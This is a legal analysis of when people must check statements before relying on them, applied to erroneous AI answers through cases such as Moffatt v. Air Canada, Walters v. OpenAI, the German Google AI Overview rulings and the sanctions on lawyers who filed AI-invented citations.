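Under section 552A of the Restatement, a listener recovers nothing if she was negligent in relying on the statement. The standard is what a careful person would have done, even if she is less knowledgeable or less shrewd. Many states have since softened this rule so that her carelessness only reduces the damages, as it does in England under a 1945 statute. Suppose a listener loses $10,000 and a court finds her 30% to blame for not checking. She would get nothing under section 552A and $7,000 where courts divide the loss. If the speaker had lied and the lie was not obvious to her, she would get the full $10,000.

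Failing to check a statement is not always contributory negligence, even when the speaker was careless rather than dishonest. In the English case of *Gran Gelato v Richcliff* (1992), a company took a tenancy after the landlord's solicitors wrongly answered a question about the leases above it. The judge refused to reduce the company's damages for failing to inquire further, because the landlord had meant the company to rely on the answer and it had done so.

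There are several reasons to expect more checking from people who rely on a careless speaker than from victims of fraud. A liar wants the listener to believe him, so he can't fairly complain that she did. The U.S. Supreme Court remarked that fraud weakens a debtor's claim to consideration, and the Restatement rejects contributory negligence as a defence to fraud because fraud is an intentional wrong. In the Supreme Court argument in *Field v. Mans*, according to the Court's transcript, the Fields' lawyer cited Judge Frank Easterbrook for the point that victims of intentional wrongs "need not take special precautions".

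Calabresi's idea of the cheapest cost avoider leads to the same result. A liar can prevent the loss simply by not lying, so making everyone he meets check his statements would waste their time. An honest speaker has to work to avoid mistakes and will still make some. If the listener can catch one in a minute, it makes sense for the law to expect her to.

The distinction doesn't help a listener much in deciding beforehand how much to check, because a lie and a careless mistake can be worded identically and she can't see the speaker's state of mind. The two tests therefore mostly settle who pays afterwards. Most wrong AI answers probably count as careless, since no one at the provider intends the particular error. If so, users would have to meet the stricter of the two standards.

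### Smith v Eric S Bush

The House of Lords gave the fullest judicial discussion of when a person may skip an available and recommended check in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989). The Estates Gazette, a property journal, reported the case at length. British home buyers usually borrowed from a building society, a kind of mortgage lender, which by law had to obtain a valuation before it lent. The buyer paid for the valuation, and a surveyor spent about half an hour looking over the house. Buyers could also hire their own surveyor to examine the structure, but about 90% did not.

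Jean Smith paid the Abbey National building society £36.89 for the valuation of a house in Norwich. She signed a form accepting that neither the society nor its surveyors vouched for the report's accuracy. The report repeated the disclaimer in red letters, and the covering letter advised her to get independent advice. The surveyors, Eric S Bush, valued the house at £16,500 and reported that it needed no essential repairs. She bought it for £18,000 without a survey of her own. Eighteen months later, bricks from the chimneys fell through the roof into the loft and the main bedroom. Someone had removed the first-floor chimney breasts and left the masonry above without proper support. The surveyor had noticed that they were gone but had not checked what was holding the chimneys up.

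The House of Lords heard her case together with that of Mr and Mrs Harris, young first-time buyers in Kidderminster. They paid their local council £22 for a valuation but never saw the report. Because the council lent them £8,505, they assumed the house was sound, and they bought it for £9,000. When they tried to sell three years later, the same valuer inspected it for the next buyer's loan and this time reported that the house had been sinking. One builder quoted £13,000 to make it safe, and another thought the job too dangerous to take on.

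The judges had to decide whether a valuer working for the lender owed the buyer a duty of care. Two appeal judges had seen difficulties with such a duty. In the Harris case, Lord Justice Kerr imagined a borrower who buys a painting with a loan and treats the lender's willingness to lend as proof of the painting's value. He thought this borrower would have no complaint if the lender had valued the painting carelessly for its own purposes. In a case from Northern Ireland, Lord Justice Gibson had said that people who habitually fail to protect themselves can't oblige somebody else to do it.

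Lord Griffiths agreed that advisers don't owe care to everyone who might use their advice. But valuers of small houses knew that about nine buyers in ten relied on them, and they got the work only because the buyer was willing to pay the fee. Gibson's objection has some force, since a widespread habit of not checking shows only that reliance is common. The habit was sensible in these cases because of the price of a second survey and because buyers reasonably trusted a qualified professional chosen by a reputable lender.

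The House of Lords then considered the disclaimers under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. The Act barred a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and let it exclude liability for other losses only if the exclusion was reasonable. In the Harris case the Court of Appeal had reasoned that the disclaimer prevented any duty from arising, so the Act did not apply. The Lords rejected this because it would have let any business escape the Act by careful wording. A judge must first ask whether the speaker would have owed a duty of care without the notice, and then whether it is fair to let the speaker rely on it, which the speaker has to prove.

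The surveyors' lawyer reasonably argued that the disclaimer was clear and prominent, that the buyer's own solicitor should have reinforced it, and that without it valuers would face more claims, write gloomier reports and charge higher fees. Lord Griffiths weighed these arguments under four headings that he thought judges should always consider.

Mrs Smith's weak bargaining position counted in her favour, because she had no effective way to object to the disclaimer. So did the cost of getting advice elsewhere. Buyers could easily arrange another survey, but they would pay twice for much the same service, and people buying the cheapest houses were often young and short of money. Lord Templeman added that if the sale then fell through, the buyer would lose both fees. The task was also not difficult, which favoured her too. The surveyor was liable only for defects that a careful visual inspection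 would reveal, and Griffiths placed that work at the lower end of a surveyor's skill.

The last factor was what each party stood to lose and who could insure against it. The loss could not exceed the value of a modest house. A surveyor would normally carry insurance for that amount, while a buyer could end up with a worthless house and no money for another. If surveyors were liable, their premiums would rise a little and all buyers would share the cost through their fees, instead of one unlucky buyer bearing the whole loss. Lord Templeman was suspicious of larger price rises. The Abbey National had begun to offer a report that involved the same work as the ordinary valuation but accepted liability, and it charged £100 more for this on a £20,000 house. He reckoned that such surcharges would bring in about £150 million across a million sales a year.

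Mrs Smith kept her damages of about £4,380, and the Harrises recovered £12,000. Buyers still bore the risk of defects that a short visual inspection could not reveal, and a surveyor did not have to move furniture or lift carpets unless something he saw gave him grounds for suspicion. In the Norwich house, the missing chimney breasts were a warning sign, and the surveyor had to follow it up because he could recognise it.

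The House of Lords confined its decision to ordinary homes. Griffiths said that buyers of very expensive houses, industrial property or large blocks of flats might well be expected to pay for their own survey, and that a professional whose advice could lead to ruinous losses might reasonably disclaim liability. The law firm Mills & Reeve reports in *Smith v Bush* that claimants have since used the ruling countless times with little challenge, and gives *Scullion v Bank of Scotland* as a well-known example of its limits. In that case, the Court of Appeal refused in 2011 to extend the duty to a man who had bought a flat to let, because the purchase was a business investment. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 has since replaced the 1977 Act for notices to consumers and applies a similar test of fairness.

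The outcome differed from *Hedley Byrne* partly because the 1977 Act did not exist when the bank gave its reference. The facts also differed. The bank was answering another business's inquiry about a customer, whereas Mrs Smith had paid for the report and was using it to buy her home.

### Consumer protection law

A buyer who sues has to explain her own behaviour. A regulator can act against a misleading business before anyone sues, so it has to consider how a typical customer would behave.

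In the United States, the *FTC Policy Statement on Deception* (Federal Trade Commission, 1983) defines a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances on a point that matters to their decisions. The agency does not have to show that anyone was actually deceived. It presumes that a claim matters if it is express or significantly involves health or safety. A company isn't liable for every foolish misreading, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

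The standard changes with the audience. If a company advertises a supposed cure to terminally ill people, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would respond, recognizing that such a person may be especially susceptible to exaggerated promises. It judges an advertisement to doctors by what doctors know.

Warnings help a company only if they work on the people who see them. The FTC recognises that reasonable consumers often don't read a whole advertisement, and sellers have to plan for that. Accurate text may not correct a false headline, and fine print or a routine disclaimer may not correct a misleading claim. If the first contact with a customer was deceptive, telling her the truth later may not cure the deception.

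The agency is less likely to bring a case when a product is cheap, bought often and easy for consumers to judge. A seller of bad coffee soon loses customers, so it has little reason to mislead them. This reasoning holds only if buyers can tell that the product is bad. Someone who asks a chatbot one question about tax law may never learn that the answer was wrong, even if she often uses the chatbot for other things.

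EU law has a similar figure, the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". In its *Compass Banca* ruling of November 2024, the EU's Court of Justice considered how careful this person is. An Italian bank had offered borrowers a personal loan together with an unrelated insurance policy, and had them sign both at once. The Italian competition authority found that many borrowers believed they could not have the loan without the policy, and fined the bank €4.7 million. The bank appealed, and an Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer should still be considered perfectly rational.

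The Court replied that "reasonably" observant does not mean perfectly observant, and that judges may take account of cognitive biases, the predictable mistakes people make when they judge and choose. But Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, think the threshold remains high. A national court has to establish that the practice materially distorted the average consumer's behaviour in the particular circumstances, not just that it might exploit a bias, and courts in different countries may well reach different results.

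In the same ruling, the Court took "reasonably well-informed" to cover what any consumer can be presumed to know, but not information specific to the transaction. The commentary *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) takes this to mean that consumers don't have to seek out important information that the trader must provide by law. On that reading, a bank could not defend itself by saying that its customers could have looked up whether the insurance was optional.

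Supplying the correct information also does not always protect the trader. Hinrichs and De Hert point to *Teekanne*, an earlier case about packets of tea, in which the Court accepted that an accurate list of ingredients may not stop the pictures on the packaging from misleading shoppers. Shoppers could have checked that list in the shop, in seconds and at no cost. The Court also accepts that people's attention varies with what they are buying.

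### Factors the rules share

Judges and regulators do not give these considerations fixed weights, and no single rule includes all of them. The same questions recur, though, and they apply as easily to a chatbot's answer, such as the one about refunds in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, as to a surveyor's report:

- Did the speaker lie, make a careless mistake, or take proper care and still get it wrong?
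- Was there a red flag that this listener, with her own knowledge, would have noticed without investigating?
- What would a second opinion have cost in money, time and delay, and could she realistically have got one?
- How much was at stake? A larger sum makes an error more harmful, but it can also make it reasonable to expect the listener to pay for her own advice.
- Which of them could more easily have insured against the loss or absorbed it?
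- Could she have refused the speaker's terms or gone to someone else?
- Did the speaker know that people in her position usually rely without checking, and had he encouraged them to?
- Did he earn money from the statement, and did any of it come from her?
- How hard was it for him to get the statement right?
- Did any warning reach her before she acted, and was it clear enough to change what a reasonable person would do?

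## Rulings on wrong AI answers given to the public

Few of the rulings on wrong AI answers concern a person who acted on one. A radio host in Georgia and two publishers in Munich sued because AI answers had falsely linked them to dishonest dealings. Among the main cases, only *Moffatt v. Air Canada* led to compensation for someone who had relied on a chatbot. All three defendants still argued that readers could or should check the answers, and the judges answered that argument in different ways.

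### The airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline sells cheaper tickets to people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the site's support chatbot told Moffatt that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to the airline's page on those fares, which ruled out claims made after the trip.

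Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for about C$1,640 and applied for the reduction within a week. The airline refused. An employee who was shown a screenshot of the chat admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had also given the link.

The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot had to be reasonable. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that a company is responsible for everything on its site.

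Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right policy elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why the "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know which part was accurate, so it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

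The check in this case would have taken one click and was probably worth making. If the chatbot's claim had a 2% chance of being wrong and a check had a 90% chance of catching the error, a minute on the linked page would have saved Moffatt about $12 on average. The tribunal did not do this calculation. Its reasoning depends on the airline being responsible for both the chatbot and the linked page, and on Moffatt having no sign that the answer was wrong, rather than on how much effort the check took. A customer who has an answer from the airline has no obvious reason to ask the airline again, and the airline could have corrected the chatbot for all bereaved passengers at once.

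The opposing view has some merit, because the link was in the answer itself and someone spending $1,640 might be expected to open a page about the discount they want. But readers usually follow a link for more detail, and would not expect the page to contradict the text that led to it.

As a small-claims decision, the ruling does not bind courts. An employee represented Air Canada and left out much of the evidence that might have helped it. The airline relied on its tariff, the standard terms of carriage, but did not produce the relevant part, so the tribunal never decided whether a contract term could have defeated the claim. The airline also did not explain how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have been giving an outdated scripted reply. The tribunal's reasoning would also cover a language model, since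 Rivers saw no difference between a chatbot and a static page. But he did not have to consider the effect of a warning that answers might be wrong, because the airline did not rely on one.

### A reader who did not believe the answer

Mark Walters presents nationally syndicated American radio shows about gun rights. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group with which both men had ties. The summary included a false statement that Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, describes the order.

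A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. The court concluded that a reader in Riehl's position would not have believed the accusation without trying to verify it. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses", and he had seen repeated warnings about mistakes. The lawsuit was also newer than that version of ChatGPT's training data, so the model could not have learned about it. Riehl found the answer suspicious and within 90 minutes knew that it was false.

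This comes close to treating a check as the normal response to a chatbot's answer, but the court tied its conclusion to what Riehl knew, much as fraud law does with red flags. A parent who has never caught ChatGPT in an error, and who asks about a subject she knows nothing about, has only the warnings in common with Riehl. The court did not decide whether the warnings alone would have been enough. Goldman notes that if they were, there would be no point in bringing this kind of defamation case.

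The court also found no negligence, and this reasoning could matter more to users who lose money by relying on an answer. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a product it knew would make things up. The court replied that this argument would make the company liable for every mistake, however hard it worked to prevent them. Walters needed evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered none. OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that the company led the industry in its efforts to reduce errors. Goldman points out that a company of OpenAI's size more or less sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it.

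A user who sues for negligence would probably face the same demand for evidence. She could try to meet it with test results for rival systems. In the Artificial Analysis test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed far less often than GPT-6.2 Astra on questions it could not answer correctly, so a court could conclude that guessing less is feasible.

Walters was a weak case in other respects. The plaintiff admitted that he had suffered no harm, and as a public figure he had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Goldman thinks judges can learn only a limited amount from it. Trial-court rulings also don't bind other courts.

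### Google's summaries in Munich

A Munich publishing house with twelve imprints runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24. In January 2026, when someone typed the shop's name into Google, the search box suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, the German for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes", described dubious business practices, subscription traps and bills for telephone calls that had never happened, and ended with advice for customers. None of the linked pages connected the publisher with the disreputable firms named in the summary. The first source Google listed, a law firm's warning about other companies, did not mention the publisher.

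The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google on 2 February by letter and email. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. On 28 May the Munich court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

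German courts have long protected search engines from liability for the pages they list, unless someone has told them of an obvious violation. The Munich judges held that this protection did not cover the summary because it was Google's own statement. Google's system had written it in its own words, under its own headings, and had added claims found in no source.

Google argued at the hearing that users could follow the links and compare, and generally knew they had to, because nobody should trust AI-generated information blindly. The judges accepted that users might be able to check, but gave two reasons why this did not help Google.

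The court's first reason came from press law. A newspaper can be liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The court applied the same rule to the summary, which was complete and understandable on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. Users therefore generally had no reason to check it. A speaker is usually still liable for a false statement even if further research could disprove it.

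The second was that Google's argument conflicted with its claim to the court that the summaries were useful. If everyone regarded them as unreliable and had to examine every link, the judges wrote, much of that usefulness would disappear.

The judges also noted that Google could check a summary against its source pages without contacting their authors, and had not done so even after the publishers complained. The court suggested that a duty to check might begin only with a complaint, but did not have to decide, since Google had received one. It refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, because the publishers could not sue the owners of the source pages, who had never made the false claims, and would otherwise have had no effective remedy.

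This last point separates the case from Moffatt's. If a reader of the Munich summary failed to check it, the loss fell mainly on the publisher, which could lose a customer without ever learning why. Telling readers to check would protect the publisher only if nearly all of them did. When a claim damages someone else, the reader has little incentive to check it, and the person it damages has the incentive but can't do the checking.

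The court did not have to decide whether Google had been careless, or whether a reader who acted on the summary had been, because the publishers sought an order to stop the claims, not damages, and under German law such an order requires no fault. The judges also did not discuss a general notice printed under the summary. Under their comparison with newspapers, a small notice at the bottom would probably not excuse a false claim at the top, but another court could treat the notice as the hint of unreliability that was missing here.

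Google told Connor (2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*) that it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final in June. No decision on an appeal had come to light by early December 2026. Because the ruling is a preliminary injunction, it can be appealed no further than Munich's higher regional court. Germany's Federal Court of Justice could rule on the question only in full proceedings or in another party's case.

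### The Berlin court's different reader

Four days after the Munich judgment, the Berlin court LG Berlin II (2026) took a different view of the same product. A perfume company had claimed that Google was using its trademarks in summaries and chatbot-style answers that listed cheap imitations of its scents and linked to the sellers.

Under EU law, a company uses a trademark only if it controls the use and makes the mark part of its own commercial communication. The Berlin judges found that Google did neither. In their view, a reasonably attentive user recognises the AI text as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to write content of its own. They thought users would understand this without a disclaimer from Google, even if the text did not expressly refer to its sources. They also found that the content depended on what other people had published and that Google did not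 steer it. The perfume seller also lost on competition law, because it does not compete with a search engine.

Law firms disagree about how far the two rulings conflict. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues they need not conflict, because both courts asked whether the text looked like search results or like a statement by Google. The Berlin summaries largely matched the pages below them, while the Munich ones contained invented claims and advice. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes two markedly different approaches and calls Berlin's closer to how AI search works. It warns that treating every summary as the provider's own statement could lead providers to suppress too much. It also says Munich's duty to compare a disputed summary with its sources may affect search companies more than the question of whose statement it is.

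SKW Schwarz's reading explains the results, but the judges disagreed about Google's control. The Munich court held Google responsible because only Google can influence the algorithms. The Berlin court looked at the choice of sources and found that Google didn't influence it. Both observations can be true, because Google can leave the choice of perfume copies to its system and still decide how that system handles a claim that no source supports.

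The Berlin view of the user helps providers less than it first appears to. Someone who believes that a summary condenses other people's pages will expect it to match them, and so has less reason to open them. Xu and colleagues' audit showed that some claims don't match. Even a reader who understands what kind of text she is reading may not know which sentence departs from its source.

Neither ruling concerned a user who had relied on an answer, nor did an earlier Frankfurt decision. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that in September 2025 the Frankfurt Regional Court accepted in principle that a wrong AI summary could unlawfully obstruct a business, but dismissed a surgeon's claim because the summary was not false.

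### What a notice or disclaimer can do

In court, a notice can change what a reasonable person would have believed, as it did in Georgia, or it can be a contract term that limits what the user may claim. In the second case, it may not matter whether the user paid attention to it.

In its December 2024 terms, OpenAI instructed users to evaluate answers and limited its liability to $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. The limit protects OpenAI only if the user agreed to it and the law allows it.

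American courts are fairly willing to enforce such terms if the user had proper notice of them and showed agreement. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), a federal appeals court refused to hold visitors to website terms that the company had mentioned in tiny grey print near a much larger button. Someone who opens an account and clicks to accept the terms has usually agreed to them, but someone who sees an AI summary above search results has not clicked to accept anything. In either case, the terms do not bind outsiders, such as Walters or the Munich publishers.

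European law gives consumers more protection. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 still bars businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by negligence, and a 1993 EU directive makes unfair standard terms in consumer contracts non-binding on consumers. A contract term therefore cannot make a British parent give up a claim for an injury to her child, though she would still have to prove that the provider owed the child a duty of care and breached it.

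For financial losses, the reasons that persuaded the House of Lords in *Smith v Eric S Bush* would only partly help a chatbot user. Like Mrs Smith, she can't negotiate, and she may not be able to afford a second opinion from a lawyer. But the surveyor had inspected one house for one known buyer, who had paid for the work. A chatbot provider may have earned nothing from the question and may not know that anything depends on the answer. A British judge could reasonably find the same disclaimer fair for a free general chatbot and unfair for a paid service sold as a source of tax advice. A company that answers questions about its own refunds has an even weaker case for relying on a disclaimer, because it wrote the policy.

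Some American states have passed laws on parts of this question. A 2024 Utah law bars a business accused of violating consumer-protection law from arguing in its defence that generative AI made the statement. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Both laws rule out something close to Air Canada's argument about its chatbot. But California's leaves other defences in place, and a company can still argue that someone else was partly at fault, including a user who didn't check the answer.

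Bills introduced in New York's 2025–26 legislative session go further. Assembly Bill 222 would stop a business that uses a chatbot in place of a human representative from disclaiming liability for materially wrong information that costs a user money. Senate Bill 7263 would let users sue the operator of a chatbot that gives advice only a licensed professional may give, even if the operator had told them they were talking to a machine. Bills that do not pass before the two-year session ends lapse and must be reintroduced.

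The New York approach would keep the notice but stop it from shifting the loss to the user. That suits a business answering questions about its own services. It is harder to defend for general chatbots if the operator's easiest response is to stop answering medical and legal questions, because people who can't afford a professional would then lose a source of help that is often right.

### Injuries and the user's own fault

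A Florida pastor sued OpenAI as a user who had followed ChatGPT's advice, so his case raises the question of how much users should check, which the German and Georgia cases did not. In a negligence claim like his, a court has to decide how much of the loss to attribute to the user's failure to check, and the answer can depend heavily on which state's law applies.

Under a 2023 change to Florida law, a person who is more than 50% to blame for his own injury generally recovers nothing for negligence. California law, which OpenAI's terms specify, would only reduce his damages by his share of the blame. Suppose a user loses $10,000 by following a chatbot's advice, and a jury finds him 60% to blame because he ignored the notice and asked nobody else. He would get nothing under the Florida rule and $4,000 under the California one. If he were 40% to blame, he would get $6,000 under either.

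The European Union's new directive on liability for defective products, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers software, including AI systems. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account how they can reasonably be expected to use it.

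Under Article 13, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. The directive's preamble gives the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the harm. That person failed to use a specific fix the maker had supplied. A general notice provides no such fix, so the example gives little support for blaming a user who disregards such a notice, unless there was something else to alert her. She would be easier to blame if the system had displayed a warning that the particular dose was uncertain and that she should ask a pharmacist.

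The directive also limits the effect of warnings. According to the preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and the maker can't exclude its liability by contract. If providers can foresee that people will act on medical answers without checking them, a warning under the message box is unlikely to be a complete defence.

Whether the directive covers wrong answers at all is less certain. Its preamble excludes information, such as the content of media files and e-books, from the definition of a product. In the *Krone* case of 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper's health tip that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

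A provider could argue that a chatbot's wrong dose is bad advice of the same kind. The user could reply that the newspaper printed a columnist's mistake, whereas the software produced the wrong dose itself, so the fault lies in how the product works. The user's argument seems stronger to me for a chatbot than for an e-book, but no ruling from the Court of Justice settles it.

The directive also leaves out purely financial losses. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of personal data files. It would not cover Moffatt's overpaid fare or a penalty caused by a wrong answer about tax.

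### When the state gives the answer

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. The following March the news site The Markup reported that its answers would have led owners to break the law. The chatbot said that employers could take a share of workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash, all of which were illegal in the city. The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened the site's warning that it might produce incorrect content. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced plans to shut it down.

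A café owner who took the tips would still owe them to her staff, since a mistake by the city can't cancel the workers' rights. By Rivers's reasoning in the Air Canada case, she had no reason to doubt the city's account of its own law. But a claim against the government is much harder to win than one against an airline.

In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), Idaho farmers had asked a government insurer's local agent whether their replanted wheat would be covered. He told them it would, but a published regulation excluded it. When drought destroyed the crop, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the insurer, treating everyone as knowing what the government had published in its official register. Air Canada made much the same argument about its web page and lost.

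The Court went further in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a retired navy welder with a disability pension, had asked a navy office how much he could earn without losing it. The office gave him an outdated rule and he took on extra work, which cost him six months' pension, nearly $4,000. The Court refused to restore it because the Constitution allows the Treasury to pay out only what Congress has authorised. That reason applies no matter how carefully a claimant checked the advice.

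*Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), by the American law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, examines the Interactive Tax Assistant, an online tool from the Internal Revenue Service that asks taxpayers questions and then gives an answer. The tool isn't a language model and doesn't make up rules, but it gives simple answers about complicated tax law. Blank and Osofsky say an agency engages in "simplexity" when it presents unsettled or intricate law as if it were plain, without telling the reader what it has left out. The answer may be too generous to one taxpayer and too strict for another, without either of them being able to tell.

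The IRS does not consider itself bound by the tool's answers. If an answer understates the tax, the taxpayer still owes the full amount with interest, and may owe a penalty. By statute the agency must cancel a penalty caused by its own wrong written advice, but only if the taxpayer asked in writing about her particular case and supplied accurate information. Clicking through a standard questionnaire does not fit that description well.

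Blank and Osofsky's main objection is that this treats taxpayers unequally. Someone who pays an accountant for an opinion can often avoid a penalty by showing that she reasonably relied on it. A taxpayer who uses the government's free tool, perhaps because she can't afford an accountant, has much less protection if the answer is wrong. She also has no practical way of checking it, since the obvious place to ask is the tax authority itself. A government could remove most of the unfairness at modest cost, and still collect the tax, by promising not to penalise anyone who answered the tool's questions honestly and followed the result.

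## Checking duties of lawyers, clinicians and people representing themselves

In general, the law asks more checking of people who pass an AI answer on to others than of people who use it for themselves. A taxpayer can often rely on her accountant's opinion because the accountant has a duty to take care over it, even when drafting it with AI. A client who gets a letter from her lawyer may not know that a chatbot wrote part of it. She never saw the notice under the message box, and the lawyer's signature gives her a good reason not to check further. In Hardwig's terms, she is deferring to somebody she assumes has seen the evidence.

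Who is harmed by an error also matters. People who act on an answer themselves usually bear the harm if it is wrong, so they have a reason to check when the stakes justify it. When a lawyer files an unchecked brief, much of the harm falls on his client, the other side and the judge. His client pays him partly because he is trained to catch errors she would miss. If she sued him, a court would rarely find her contributorily negligent just for trusting his written advice.

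### Lawyers and invented cases

In 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca, filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that the case was real and could be found in the main legal databases. He did not search those databases, and asking the same AI again does not count as checking under the definition used here.

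In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, any more than in getting help from a junior lawyer. But he held that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file, and he imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers in the case. According to Steptoe's *Judge Castel Sanctions Lawyers Who Submitted Fake Cases Generated by ChatGPT*, he would not have sanctioned them if they had admitted the problem at once, so the penalty was largely for what they did after failing to check.

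England's leading judgment is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey and Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In the first, a barrister, Sarah Forey, cited five cases that did not exist when arguing that a London council should house a homeless man. She denied using AI for research, but said she might have drawn on AI summaries in her search results without realising what they were. In the second, the client had used AI tools to research his claim. Stephenson Harwood's *Law and error* explains that his solicitor put the results before the court without checking them.

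The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work. The solicitor therefore could not excuse himself by saying that his client had done the research, and the judges referred him to his regulator.

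In the first case, the judges cleared the paralegal, who had passed every question to the two lawyers. They referred her supervisor, a solicitor who ran an overstretched legal charity and had never checked barristers' citations. According to *What does Ayinde tell us about the use of AI* (Tumbridge, Peake and Abbott, 2025), Forey's conduct met the threshold for contempt of court, but the judges did not begin proceedings, partly because she was so junior.

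### How much a lawyer has to check

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, its 2024 ethics guidance on generative AI, makes the amount of checking depend on "the GAI tool and the specific task". Under the opinion, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise hundreds of contracts may not need to read them all if he has already compared the tool's summaries with a sample of the documents and found them accurate. Magnus's objection to calibrating trust this way is weaker when the task stays the same and the person judging the sample is competent to do so.

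Checking only a sample of citations works poorly, because a single invented case can discredit a brief and looking one up costs little. If a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour, a one-minute search costs $5. If 2% of claims are wrong and a check catches 90% of errors, as assumed earlier, the search is worthwhile when a fake citation would cost more than about $278. Reading the case for fifteen minutes costs $75 and is worthwhile when an error would cost more than about $4,200.

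Court penalties raise the lawyer's own share of that loss. In February the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 for failing to verify a brief drafted largely or entirely by AI and then not being forthcoming about it.

Confirming that each cited case existed would not have caught the errors in Steven Howe's brief in the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026). The trial court had appointed Howe to defend a man who could not pay for a lawyer. For the appeal, a member of Howe's staff uploaded documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal database Westlaw, and Howe worked on its draft for six hours. The brief reached the court with the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results". Every authority in it was real, but three quotations were invented, and the brief claimed that an earlier court had reversed a sentencing decision when that court had upheld it.

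The Sixth Circuit held that lawyers must verify AI work even when a trusted legal supplier provides the tool. It removed Howe from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and sent its opinion to disciplinary officials. Some evidence supports its caution about specialist tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found errors in 17% to 33% of answers from legal research systems that look up sources before answering. Those systems are now old, and current ones probably do better.

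Three weeks earlier the same court had imposed much heavier penalties in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026). Two Tennessee lawyers had filed briefs with more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements, and had refused to explain how this happened. Each had to pay $15,000, and together they owed the other side's legal fees and double its costs. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the court made no finding that AI had produced the citations, because lawyers must read what they cite whether or not they used AI.

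Judge John Bush argues that the duty serves the courts as well as the client. Courts work quickly because judges can largely trust a lawyer's account of the law. Once these two lawyers had lost that trust, the judges had to verify every citation themselves. If the lawyer who signs a brief checks it carefully, the opponent and the judges don't each have to repeat the work. Kegler Brown reports that appeals courts agree on the duty but not on how harshly to punish a breach.

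### The count of cases

Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better AI tools for the decline, and doesn't think the total is large, all things considered.

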